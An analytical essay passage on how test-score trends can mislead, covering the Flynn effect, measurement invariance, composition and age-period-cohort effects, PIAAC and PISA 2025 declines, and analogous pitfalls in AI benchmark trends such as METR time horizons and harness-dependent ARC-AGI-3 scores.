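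A general factor drawn from three subtests is narrow, since it reflects only what matrices, words and numbers have in common. If scores on one of the three rise alone, the model will tend to attribute the rise to that subtest. The result also doesn't explain why scores on the matrices rose. Nordmo and colleagues allow that young men may have become better at finding rules in patterns, or may have become familiar with this type of puzzle. Armstrong and Woodley (2014) prefer an explanation close to familiarity. In their model, as Fuchs summarises it, school and everyday life have taught people the kinds of rule that matrices use and made them quicker to apply those rules.

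### Dated items and the French decline

The fall on the Norwegian word test could also reflect a change in vocabulary rather than ability, since words that were ordinary in 1954 may have gone out of use. Something similar evidently happened in France, where two researchers reported in 2015 that scores on the adult Wechsler test had fallen over the decade from 1999. Gonthier and colleagues (2021) traced the fall to outdated vocabulary and general-knowledge items. This is an example of differential item functioning, in which items become easier or harder for people of the same ability. According to Fuchs, Gonthier and colleagues recommend comparing generations on tests that need as little cultural knowledge as possible.

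The safest summary of the French case is that there was no decline. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* describes the reanalysis as showing no decline, while Fuchs calls the true trend positive. Fuchs also reports a later analysis by Gonthier and Grégoire (2022), in which more than half the items of several Wechsler scales did not keep the same meaning over time. The items had become harder, which hid a gain of about 3 IQ points a decade, as much as the usual estimate of the whole Flynn effect.

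Obsolete items, such as words that have fallen out of use, make the gains recorded in norm comparisons too small because they lower people's scores on the old edition, as Flynn argued in his lecture *Beyond the Flynn Effect*. Familiar puzzle formats, such as matrices, make the gains too large. A test with both old words and matrices can therefore contain both errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

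### Falling scores in Germany, rising scores in Vienna

Two recent studies passed a test of strict invariance but reached opposite results. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) covers 19,474 15-year-olds who took a short reasoning test alongside PISA in 2012, 2018 or 2022. Each of the 16 items showed a sequence of three geometric figures, and the student had to pick the two elements that continued it. Scores fell by 0.34 to 0.38 standard deviations, depending on whether latent or raw scores were used. The researchers convert this to 4.7 to 5.2 IQ points a decade, apparently by counting 2012 to 2022 as eleven years. Counting it as ten years gives 5.1 to 5.7 points.

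Fuchs used Raven's matrices, a 60-item test of the same general type as the Norwegian one, with 1,223 German-speaking people aged 14 to 87. Scores rose by 0.61 standard deviations between 2001 and 2024, or 4 IQ points a decade. By a rough calculation, the margin of error puts the rise between about 3 and 5 points a decade, so chance can't account for the difference between the studies.

Both studies suggest that narrow skills follow their own trends. Oberleiter and colleagues speculate that young people get less practice with shapes because they read fewer maps and solve fewer puzzles. Fuchs classifies the two tests under separate abilities, figural and inductive reasoning. Separate trends in narrow skills seem unconvincing as a full explanation, because both tests require people to find a rule in a series of shapes.

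The change of format in Germany deserves more suspicion. Students took the test on paper in 2012 and on computers in 2018 and 2022, and most of the decline (0.25 of the 0.34 standard deviations in latent scores) came between 2012 and 2018. Oberleiter and colleagues argue that invariance rules out the format as a cause, but it rules out only a format that made some items harder than others. If working on a screen made all 16 items harder by a similar amount, the data would pass the invariance test just as well, as in the example of the two familiar words.

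Their test was also less demanding than the word "strict" suggests. Researchers commonly accept the stricter of two models if the comparative fit index, which has a maximum of 1, falls by no more than 0.01. Here it fell from 0.968 to 0.964, but the looser model already held loadings and item difficulties equal, so the comparison checked only the last step. Judging by the published fit statistics, the index would have fallen by about 0.009 from a model that held nothing equal, which is still within the limit, but only by a small margin.

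From 2018 to 2022, when everyone took the test on a computer, German scores fell by only 0.8 to 1.4 IQ points. It is therefore more certain that scores fell than how much they fell, though those four years also included the pandemic.

The evidence for the Viennese rise also has weaknesses. Fuchs recruited the 2024 participants through flyers at tram stops and posts on Facebook and Reddit, and they came to a university laboratory without pay. He matched them to the 2001 sample by age, sex and education, but this can't correct for differences in how much people like puzzles. Scores dipped slightly from 2001 to 2011, then rose by 6.6 points between 2018 and 2024. Only about a tenth of a population aged 16 to 85 is replaced in six years, so new generations can't have produced most of that rise. Fuchs trusts only the comparison of 2001 with 2024, because the other samples differ in age and education.

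Many participants also scored near the maximum, and the average in 2024 was 52.7 of the 60 items. To test invariance, Fuchs had to drop the 30 items that at least 90% of people solved, so the finding of strict invariance covers only the harder half of the test.

Both trends could be real because the participants were born in different years. The average participant in Vienna was born around 1957 in the first sample and around 1981 in the last, while the German students were born around 1996 and 2006. A rise across the earlier births and a fall across the later ones would resemble the Danish conscript record, although this doesn't explain why the Viennese scores didn't rise before 2011. A bridge study that randomly assigned German students to the paper or the computer version would at least show how much of their decline was due to the format.

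### Flynn's decathlon and the charge of hollow gains

If scores can rise without a rise in *g*, it is unclear whether such a gain counts as a gain in intelligence. In the same lecture, Flynn answers with a comparison to the decathlon. Athletes who are good at one event tend to be good at the others, so a factor analysis of their results would find a general athletic factor. If the 100 metres then became fashionable, performance over thirty years might rise by one standard deviation in the sprint, by half of one in the hurdles and not at all in the high jump. The three events' similar loadings on the general factor would have predicted similar gains. The factor would still be there, because the best athletes would still be better than average at everything.

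On this view, the correlations behind *g* describe how people differ within a static social context, where everyone faces roughly the same schools, jobs and pastimes. They hold only in that context, so a forecaster can't use them to predict which skills will improve together when society changes. Lubke (2003) makes the same point more generally, arguing that differences within a group need not have the same sources as differences between groups.

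Flynn's main evidence comes from the Wechsler test for children. Between 1947 and 2002, Americans gained 24 points on Similarities, which asks what two things have in common, but only 4 on Vocabulary and 2 each on Arithmetic and Information. All four subtests load heavily on *g*. If a rise in *g* were the only cause, each gain would equal the subtest's loading times that rise, and the four gains would be close together. Flynn explains the Similarities gain by saying that people have learned to classify the world as science does. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, children once said that dogs hunt rabbits and now say that both are mammals.

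Critics call such gains hollow, arguing that people have become better at particular subtests without becoming more intelligent. Much of their evidence comes from the method of correlated vectors, which correlates subtests' *g*-loadings with their gains. Te Nijenhuis (2013) pooled 11 such results, covering 16,663 people, and estimated a correlation of −0.38, meaning that the subtests that measure *g* best tended to show smaller gains. Armstrong and Woodley take such results as evidence that the Flynn effect does not occur on *g*. The results for American children in *To g or Not to g?* fit this pattern only partly. Their gains were larger than the loadings implied on the performance subtests, such as arranging blocks, and smaller on the verbal ones.

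A negative correlation between subtests' *g* loadings and their score gains can occur even if *g* has risen. If *g* rises by 5 points, a subtest with a loading of 0.8 gains 4 points and one with a loading of 0.5 gains 2.5. If familiarity adds another 10 points to the second subtest, its total gain is 12.5, much larger than the first subtest's gain despite its lower loading. The correlation therefore shows that something other than *g* changed, but not whether *g* changed as well.

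Flynn also objects to the logic of the charge in an essay for *Shattering Intelligence*, an online debate at Cato Unbound. If researchers dismiss every trend that departs from *g* for that reason, no trend could ever count as evidence against the importance of *g*. He adds that if people improved at the piano but not the organ, musicians would still care. The intelligence researcher Linda Gottfredson replied that Flynn's core argument rests on logical fallacies. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer thought that even Flynn conceded too much to *g*, which Turkheimer regards as a convenient convention, like the prime meridian.

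Flynn seems right that a skill can improve, and matter, while *g* stays the same. But this does not address gains that come from familiarity with the test. On those, Flynn argues that practice with IQ tests adds a few points and then quickly stops helping, whereas American scores kept rising for seventy years. This is a good argument that the rise did not come from familiarity with being tested, but it is less convincing against the possibility that people slowly learned the rules used in matrix problems, which could easily have taken seventy years. Either way, a forecaster can't use a rise on one subtest to predict a rise on another, however strongly the two correlate among people tested in the same year.

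### Whether abilities are coming apart

If people increasingly specialise, the correlations among their abilities should weaken. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* tests for this in Austrian norming samples of 1,392 people. A single factor explained 90.8% of the variance in six subscales in 2005, 90.1% in 2011 and 89.2% in 2018, while scores rose. The confidence intervals overlap, so the decline could be due to chance. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) reports a larger fall, of 3.7 to 6.6 percentage points between 2005 and 2024, among 1,267 German speakers. Scores again rose on all six subscales, with the largest gains among low scorers.

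Correlations between tests may also have weakened because low scorers caught up. This makes people more alike in general ability, which weakens correlations even if nobody has specialised. Suppose shared ability and skills specific to each test contribute equally to the variance of two tests, which then correlate at 0.50. If the variance of the shared ability falls by a fifth and nothing else changes, the correlation drops to 0.44. *To g or Not to g?* warns for related reasons against reading a change in correlations as a change in the average level of *g*. Andrzejewski and colleagues also found that gains among older Europeans were unrelated to changes in how strongly the tests correlated. Specialisation is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is still weak.

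### What invariance could mean for AI systems

Epoch's index makes an invariance assumption of its own. Its formula gives two systems of equal capability the same expected score on a benchmark, even if one came out in 2023 and the other in 2026. An analyst could check this much as Nordmo and colleagues checked the Norwegian test, by adding a direct effect of release date for each benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D) + β × release date)

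If β were positive for coding benchmarks and negative for image benchmarks, newer systems would be better at code and worse at images than older systems with the same overall capability. A capability score of 2 would then mean different abilities in different years. Ho and colleagues already found such differences between developers, so if the leading developer or its priorities change, the index can keep rising smoothly while the mix of skills changes.

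Drift also has different causes in AI models than in people. A finished model does not change, so prior exposure to the test questions can increase only in later models, which developers train on newer text that may include those questions.

Flynn's warning about static contexts applies more strongly to AI. Psychologists can estimate *g* from people of one generation who grew up under similar conditions. The models in Epoch's data come from several years in which scores rose on nearly every benchmark. Any two scores that rise over time will correlate across such a sample, even if the skills behind them are unrelated, just as height correlates with vocabulary among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age. The good fit of a single capability number is therefore weak evidence that AI systems have anything like a general factor. Models released within the same few months would make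 a fairer sample, but it would be small and would include many closely related models from the same company.

Comparing AI systems with people requires invariance between the two, which is even harder to achieve. An IQ test can be short because human abilities are correlated, so a person who solves difficult matrices can almost certainly also count the shapes in them. A machine's abilities may not be correlated in this way. Researchers could check directly by ranking the items by difficulty for people and for AI systems, then comparing the rankings. If a system fails items that nearly everyone solves and solves items that few people can, its total may equal a person's without reflecting the same ability, and converting that total to an IQ with human norms would be meaningless.

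## Who is tested, and who is missing

Even on a perfectly invariant test, the average can fall while every group that takes it improves. Suppose that 80% of the people who take a college admission test come from well-funded schools and average 520, while the other 20% average 440. Some years later, pupils from well-funded schools average 525 and the others 450, but each group now makes up half the total:

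0.8 × 520 + 0.2 × 440 = 504

0.5 × 525 + 0.5 × 450 = 487.5

Both groups have improved, but the average has dropped by 16.5 points. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in who takes the test rather than in anyone's ability.

Analysts who know the groups can remove this effect by holding each group's share constant. With the old 80/20 split, the later average would have been 510, so better performance added 6 points and the shift in shares took away 22.5. With the new 50/50 split in both years, better performance adds 7.5 points and the shift takes away 24. The percentage of a decline attributed to composition therefore depends partly on which split analysts hold constant. Both calculations also miss changes within the groups. If more of the weaker pupils at well-funded schools start taking the test, the resulting drop in the average will look like a decline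 in ability.

### The SAT decline

The decline in SAT scores that Flynn contrasted with rising IQs began after 1963 and lasted until about the end of the 1970s. In October 1975, the College Board, which runs the SAT, appointed a panel to explain the decline. The panel's report was Wirtz's *On further examination* (1977).

Turnbull (1985), in *Student Change, Program Change*, writes that a changing pool of test-takers explained the 1960s decline fairly well. Teenagers were staying in education longer, so more students with weak academic skills took the test. Studies done in the 1970s found no comparable change behind the second part of the decline, which occurred mainly in that decade.

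Reading scores also fell among pupils who never applied to college. *Changes in the Verbal Abilities of High School Seniors* (1977) reports that the average reading score of high school seniors dropped between 1960 and 1972. Changes in who chose to take the SAT can't explain that drop. But if more struggling teenagers stayed in school until their senior year, the seniors of 1972 were also a less selective group than those of 1960. Only a sample of everyone that age, in or out of school, could show how much young people's reading had changed.

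The Mackinac Center's *What do other researchers have to say about the recent trends*, a summary by an American think tank, attributes perhaps a fifth of the total decline to changes in ethnic composition. This doesn't contradict Turnbull, because a pool of test-takers can also change in other ways.

The SAT trend of the 1960s is compatible with rising IQs because the SAT and IQ tests followed different populations. The fall of the 1970s is harder to explain this way. The Mackinac Center adds that the decline was concentrated among pupils born before 1963 and moved up through the school grades with them. That looks like an effect of birth year, but such effects are hard to separate from the effects of age and test year.

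### Age, period and cohort

Researchers call the year of testing the period. In the simplest model, age, period and cohort each have a straight-line effect on scores:

score = a × age + p × period + c × cohort

Age equals period minus cohort, so age − period + cohort is always zero. Anyone can therefore add k times that quantity to the model, for any number k, without changing a single predicted score:

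score = (a + k) × age + (p − k) × period + (c + k) × cohort

Suppose people lose 0.2 points with each year of age, and neither period nor cohort matters. Setting k to 0.2 gives a different explanation of the same scores. Ageing has no effect, a period effect lowers everyone's score by 0.2 points each year, and each birth year starts 0.2 points above the one before. A larger sample wouldn't help to choose between these explanations, because both predict the same score for every person.

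They also lead to the same forecast as long as all the trends continue, but their forecasts differ once a cause stops. If current conditions are lowering adults' scores, the scores should stabilise when those conditions end, whereas ageing will continue.

The data do determine some combinations of the three effects. Comparing people of the same age in different years gives p + c, and following one cohort as it ages gives a + p. Comparing older with younger people in a single year gives a − c, so a survey from one year can't show how much people lose with age. Sudden changes are easier to attribute than steady ones, because no combination of straight-line trends can reproduce, for example, a drop in scores at every age in the same year.

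Separating the effects of age, period and cohort requires an assumption from outside the data. *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (Dworak, Revelle and Condon, 2023) describes an analysis of American adults' vocabulary between 1974 and 2016. After adjusting for education, age and cohort, the analysis attributed a loss of about 0.08 standard deviations per decade to period. That may be right, but vocabulary scores alone can't establish that the steady part of the decline is due to period rather than cohort.

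### Are adults getting worse?

Thirty-one countries and economies took part in the 2023 round of PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, and the OECD can compare 27 of them with earlier rounds. *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (OECD, 2024) reports that over the previous decade literacy improved significantly only in Finland and Denmark, while numeracy improved in eight countries. In many countries, literacy fell most among the weakest readers.

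PIAAC draws a new sample in each round, so it can't directly show that individual adults have lost skills, as "adults are getting worse" suggests. The average score can also fall because the population has changed.

Ageing is one such change, but its effect on the average is probably modest. If adults over 55 score 30 points below everyone else and their share of the sample rises from 20% to 25%, the average falls by 1.5 points, which is small compared with the 50-point width of each of PIAAC's middle proficiency levels. Analysts can also remove the effect of ageing by comparing people of the same age, which leaves the combined effect of period and cohort.

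Migration has mattered more in a few countries. In a passage reposted by societas.online, the OECD estimates that average proficiency in Austria, Germany, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden would have been around 5 points higher if the number of immigrants and their proficiency relative to natives had stayed the same. The OECD judges this too small to account fully for the fall in literacy in Austria and New Zealand. The estimate also includes changes in the gap between immigrants and natives, which widened by 28 points in Germany, so it doesn't measure the effect of population composition alone.

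Education is a more misleading way to divide a population. If four people score 90, 100, 110 and 120, and only the last has a degree, the non-graduates average 100 and the graduates 120. If the person who scored 110 had also earned a degree, without any effect on their score, the averages would be 95 and 115. Both would be 5 points lower, even though everyone's score would be the same and the overall average would still be 105.

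OECD's *How adults' proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* reports that literacy gaps between social groups grew in most countries because adults with poorly educated parents did worse than a decade earlier. As education spreads, fewer people have such parents, and those who do may be more disadvantaged than the same group was before. The decline could be real, but a change in who belongs to the group would also produce it.

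Refusals to take part can hide a real decline in scores or create a false one. Suppose that people who refuse would have scored, on average, 20 points below those who agree. If participation drops from 70% to 50%, the participants' average rises by 4 points relative to the whole population's, which would hide a real fall of 4 points. If those who refused were instead busy professionals who would have scored higher, the same drop in participation would lower the participants' average relative to the population's. Statisticians adjust for known characteristics, such as age and education, but weak readers may be more likely to refuse than other people of the same age and education.

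OECD's *The methodology of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* covers response rates and the doorstep interview, a few short questions for people who don't know the language well enough to take the survey. If statisticians estimate scores for these people in one round and leave them out of another, the average will change for that reason alone. The first round used laptops, with paper for people who were not comfortable with computers, and the 2023 round used tablets. OECD's *Insights and Interpretations* (2024) warns about Poland, where a high share of respondents gave unusual patterns of answers.

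The effects of ageing and migration seem too small to explain the larger declines, so literacy has probably weakened in some countries, especially among the lowest performers. It is much less clear that individual adults have lost skills. Comparing people born in the 1970s, for example, across the two rounds would help answer that question, but the result would still mix the effects of getting older with those of other changes between the rounds.

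### Conscripts, pupils and volunteers

Conscript testing largely avoids refusals because the state requires nearly every young man to turn up. Giangrande (2021) contrasts conscript data with norm comparisons between editions of a test. Since the men are all about the same age, the trend gives p + c directly. Conscript data are a good record of how young men differ from earlier young men, but they leave out women and any changes in ability after conscription. Migration can also change the population of young men being tested.

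School surveys include both sexes but miss anyone who has left school. If a country keeps more struggling 15-year-olds in school, its PISA average can fall because more of them are included in the test. The problem is worse at 17, when more people have left, and it affected NAEP's series for that age, which is now interrupted.

Publishers of IQ tests exclude some people from their norming samples, and the rules can change. Dworak and colleagues describe a 2007 analysis by Russell of three norming samples for the adult Wechsler test. The publisher had applied stricter exclusions to the latest sample, which probably made it too able relative to the earlier ones. The unadjusted results suggested that American IQ gains would end by about 2024, but after allowing for the stricter exclusions, Russell thought the gains might end as early as 2004.

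Volunteer samples can be far larger, but researchers have little control over who joins. Dworak and colleagues analysed 394,378 American adults who took a free online personality survey between 2006 and 2018. They found it through search engines, social media and websites about personality. About 65% were women, and the median age was 29. Each person answered some of a larger set of reasoning questions, 35 of which stayed in use throughout.

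The size of the decline depends on the comparison. Among people of the same age, scores on the 35 questions fell by an average of 0.013 standard deviations a year, or about 2 IQ points a decade. Adjusting for education raised the decline to 0.021, or about 3 points a decade. Among people with the same level of education, with no adjustment for age, the decline was 0.029, or more than 4 points a decade. Scores for mentally rotating three-dimensional shapes rose by 0.030 standard deviations a year between 2011 and 2018, or by half as much after adjusting for education.

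The adjustment matters so much because later participants had more education. Whether it improves the estimate depends on why they had more. If the website began to attract people with more education, the adjustment is right because it compares similar people. But if education had expanded across the country, the adjustment could show a decline that didn't happen, as with the four people above. Both changes probably happened to some extent.

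Adjusting for age, sex and education cannot correct for a change in the sort of person who fills in personality surveys online, which could easily have happened over twelve years. Dworak warned against concluding that Americans are becoming less intelligent. In Northwestern University's *Americans' IQ scores are lower in some areas, higher in one* (2023), she suggests that people may just have become worse at taking this kind of test. But mental rotation scores rose, and a general drop in the volunteers' ability or effort should have lowered those too, so something more specific must also have changed.

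### Which AI systems get a score

An AI trend usually describes systems that a company has released and someone has chosen to test. METR says its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* should not be treated as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR has limited staff and gives priority to models whose results will inform a risk assessment, though it sometimes measures one out of curiosity. Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 were among the recent models without a time horizon in the 2 September 2026 copy.

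In the formula above, a is zero for AI systems because a finished model doesn't age. Retesting the same model in another year therefore isolates the effect of the test and its conditions. For example, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) retested GPT-5 on a changed task suite, and the estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes.

But METR repeated the test for only 14 of its 33 models. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, a few would have needed major changes to the harness, and some had been far from the frontier when they were released. Leaving out the weak models should make little difference to a trend in the best ones. The withdrawn models are a greater loss, because nobody outside those companies can measure them now.

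With the new suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, but the two estimates are based on slightly different sets of models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new tasks.

Many charts show only the models that set records. Poleg's *The Task Horizon*, for example, plots the running maximum across 26 models that METR has measured. Such a line can never fall. It also favours lucky results, because a model is more likely to set a record if its score happens to be too high.

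METR's published interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320, so the typical error is a factor of about 1.4. If equally good models had independent errors of that size, the best result would on average be about 50% too high with five models and about 90% too high with twenty. The actual overestimate is smaller because all the models attempt the same tasks, so their errors are partly shared. But if evaluators test more models each year, the best result will tend to rise a little even without progress.

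The highest-scoring model can also differ by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra leads in mathematics with 170, but Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering, with 167 to Astra's 164. A forecaster interested in software should therefore use the software scores.

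Tracking a single company creates another composition problem. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, accepts that Anthropic's public models have improved faster recently, but argues that much of this was the company catching up with the frontier. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders for a while, even if the leaders' own pace hasn't changed.

### Unreleased models and interrupted series

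A company's public models can lag well behind the ones it has already built. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its access that spring to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk assessment. In the autumn, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the evidence included three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October.

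Including internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He says that public models alone could support a case for a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace, but that this reading no longer works once internal models are included.

Adding unreleased models at the end of a series can also make progress appear to accelerate. Suppose a company's models gain a steady 12 points a year and it releases each one six months after training. A chart of public models by release date shows 12 points a year. If an analyst ends the chart with a model that has just finished training, the last year shows 18 points, because that model is six months ahead of anything public. The pace seems to have risen by half, though it hasn't changed. To avoid this, an analyst should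 date every model by the end of its training and include unreleased models from earlier years where they exist, such as the one from 2022 that METR saw.

Outsiders can't do much of this checking. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that companies decide how much access to give groups like METR. The estimate of 1.9 deserves weight because independent researchers produced it with unusual access. For now, though, it describes only one company, and its confidence interval doesn't account for doubts about evidence that outsiders haven't seen.

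A series can also stop when it would be most informative. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its tasks. It had added no other model by 2 September. The strongest models had become too capable for the tasks to measure reliably, but someone who saw only the chart might have thought that progress had paused. Leaving such models out, or recording them all as 16 hours, would bias a forecast towards slow growth. It is better to enter them as "at least 16 hours" and use a statistical method that accepts lower bounds.

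The gap ended on 20 November 2026, when METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Capabilities were still growing exponentially on tasks with answers that a computer can check, but the models did worse on work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the designs useful.

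The new tasks make it possible to measure strong models again, but a forecaster who wants to extend the old trend line still has to link the two sets of tasks. The models released since May that were too strong for the old tasks can't provide that link.

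## Effort, tools and other conditions of testing

Two people of equal ability can get different scores on the same test because one tries harder, has more time or uses a calculator. A score therefore depends on effort, time limits and tools as well as ability. If these conditions change over the years, the average score can change even when the questions and the test-takers' abilities stay the same.

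Tests record only what people do on the day, which may differ from what they are able to do. A correct answer is good evidence that the test-taker can solve the problem, unless they guessed or cheated, but a wrong answer is weaker evidence that they can't, because they may not have tried.

Suppose a student tries on a share *e* of the questions and guesses on the rest, where *g* is the chance that a guess is right. The Rasch formula then becomes

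P(correct) = e × exp(θ − δ) / (1 + exp(θ − δ)) + (1 − e) × g

A student with an ability of 1 who tries on every question of difficulty 0 solves 73% of them. If the student guesses on a tenth of the questions and each has four options, the figure drops to 68%, and an analyst who assumes full effort will estimate an ability of 0.77. The estimate drops more for stronger students. An ability of 3 would be estimated as 2, while the estimate for an ability of −1 would hardly change, because a student that weak does about as well by guessing. If everyone's effort drops equally, the estimated gap between strong and weak students should therefore narrow.

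### Reading scores in PISA 2025

PISA is a good place to look for changes in effort because students gain nothing from a high score. Schleicher (2026) notes in *PISA 2025* that they don't revise for the test and that it doesn't affect their grades.

In the latest PISA results, published in September 2026, the average across 35 OECD countries fell by 14 points in reading and 9 in mathematics between 2022 and 2025, with no significant change in science (OECD, *Student performance in PISA 2025*). The reading drop was the largest between any two rounds, according to the OECD's Secretary-General (Cormann, 2026). Students aged about 15 typically gain about 20 points in a year of schooling, but the OECD warns against converting every difference into school years, because the gain ranges from about 10 points in Serbia to 25 in the United Kingdom.

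Students also became more likely to rush. PISA's reading test opens with a fluency task, in which students judge simple statements. A "hasty reader" makes more than one error on this task and finishes it faster than 99% of the accurate readers in the same country and language group (Hendrick, 2026, *The Great Reading Recession*). The OECD's summary puts the share of hasty readers at 9% in 2025, nearly double the 2018 share. But the main chapter reports a rise from almost 7% to 11%, and NDTV's *Are Teenagers Becoming Weaker Readers In Digital Age?* gives 6.6% and 11.4% for the 35 OECD countries. The 9% may be an average over a different set of countries.

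Hasty readers alone can't explain the decline. Their share rose by 4.8 percentage points while reading scores fell by 25 points. If each additional hasty reader scored 100 points lower than they would have by reading carefully, which is a very large loss, the average would fall by 4.8 points, or about a fifth of the decline. Many of them probably read poorly anyway, so the true contribution could be smaller. But the strict definition misses students who rush only a little, or only on the harder texts.

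Hendrick thinks hasty reading raises serious questions about the validity of PISA. He also warns against using it as proof that teenagers can no longer concentrate, because hasty reading is a behaviour. Some students may have learned that skimming for a plausible answer is usually good enough.

### Tired, careless or less willing?

In a technical annex, the OECD looked for signs that students had become tired or careless during the two-hour test. PISA assigns test booklets at random, so some students take reading in the first hour and others in the second. In every year examined, those who took it second scored more than 10 points lower on average. If growing fatigue had caused the decline, this gap should have widened, but it did not. In most countries, the fall since 2018 was steeper among students who took reading first.

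The OECD also compared results on the same science questions at the beginning, middle and end of the test. A quarter of the students took a version in which three sets of questions rotated through these positions. In most countries, students did slightly worse on the same questions when they came later, and the drop exceeded 4 percentage points in Bulgaria, Israel and Thailand. But countries with larger drops did not have steeper declines in scores over time. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of first and second hours, because it shows how much students tired in 2025 but not whether they tired more than before.

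The OECD looked for signs of carelessness in the questionnaire about school life. It includes six statements about belonging, three positive and three negative, such as "I make friends easily at school" and "I feel lonely at school". A student who ticks the same answer for all six is probably not reading them. On average across 23 OECD countries, fewer students did so in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. The share of students who chose "strongly agree" for all six or "strongly disagree" for all six rose most in Latvia, from 0.9% to 2.2%. Latvia's average reading score also fell the most, by 45 points. Even if those additional 1.3% of students had each lost 200 points through carelessness, the Latvian average would have dropped by less than 3 points.

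From this evidence, the OECD's annex concludes that fatigue plays no significant role in the trends and suggests that students were no less engaged than before. Yet the main chapter lists a lower willingness to make an effort among the likely causes. That claim rests partly on students' own reports. In most countries, they said they put less effort into the test than students had in 2018 and 2022. It also rests on the rise in fast, wrong answers and on scores falling more in the later sections of the reading test than in the earlier ones.

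These findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because comparing the two hours can detect effort that declines during the test but not effort that was lower from the start. Similarly, a test of invariance can't detect a change that makes every item harder by the same amount. The steeper fall late in the reading test could mean that students give up on long texts sooner, even when they are not generally tired. Self-reports are weak evidence of this, however, because students who find the questions hard may claim, to save face, that they didn't try.

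Two other results count against a general loss of effort as the main cause. Science scores hardly changed, although students took the science test on the same day. The reading gap between the weakest and strongest tenth also widened slightly, by about 3 points, whereas an equal drop in everyone's effort should have narrowed it. A more specific change fits better, since between 2018 and 2025 success rates fell fastest on questions about long texts. Between 2018 and 2022, they fell least where students only had to find a single piece of information.

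We cannot tell from these data whether students have become unable to work through a long text or unwilling to do so for a test that doesn't count. Scoring may also affect the average slightly. The OECD reports that students left fewer questions unreached, apparently because they answered quickly. If statisticians ignore questions that a student never reached but mark rushed guesses as wrong, the average can fall just because more students finish.

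Paying students is a more direct way to measure effort. In *Measuring Success in Education* (2019), Gneezy, List and colleagues offered some high school students money for correct answers to PISA mathematics questions. The students heard about the reward just before the test, so they had no time to study. Scores rose substantially among Americans but not among students in Shanghai. The gap between what students can do and what they do on the test therefore differs between countries, and it could differ between years. If the OECD paid a small random group of students in every round of PISA, it could see whether that gap was growing.

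### Composition and school closures

The OECD also found that changes in the make-up of the student population do not explain the overall decline. Its evidence on school closures is less conclusive, and it concludes that there is no simple relationship between the length of closures and later reading scores. Sweden kept its schools open between February and June 2020, while Costa Rica and Colombia closed theirs for about 20 weeks. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 21 points in Sweden and 9 in Colombia, and did not change significantly in Costa Rica.

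One weakness of this comparison is that the closures came before the 2022 test, so any immediate damage was already in the 2022 scores. The change since then shows only delayed effects and recovery. Starting in 2015 avoids this problem and gives the same order. Over the decade, the trend in reading was −36 points in Sweden, −23 in Colombia and −14 in Costa Rica. We can't rule out an effect of closures from three countries, because Sweden might have fallen even further if it had closed its schools. But these results make it hard to believe that closures were the main reason some countries declined more than others.

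The average reading score had also been falling since about 2012, well before the pandemic. The OECD suggests several causes that may have acted together, including less reading for pleasure, more social media and more absence from school. Some of its evidence is correlational, such as the finding that reading scores tended to fall more in countries where fewer students called themselves curious than before (r = 0.54). Education Week's *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* (2026) points out that PISA does not support conclusions about cause and effect.

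### One AI model, two scores

AI systems don't get bored, but their scores depend even more than people's on the conditions of testing. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the model had two scores on the same benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%, both from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring, and then reach the goal. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so 62.7% does not mean that Astra solved 62.7% of the games.

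The two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model keeps only the notes that it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for it. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and shortens long conversations into summaries, a technique called compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of each run. The costs below are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

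| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

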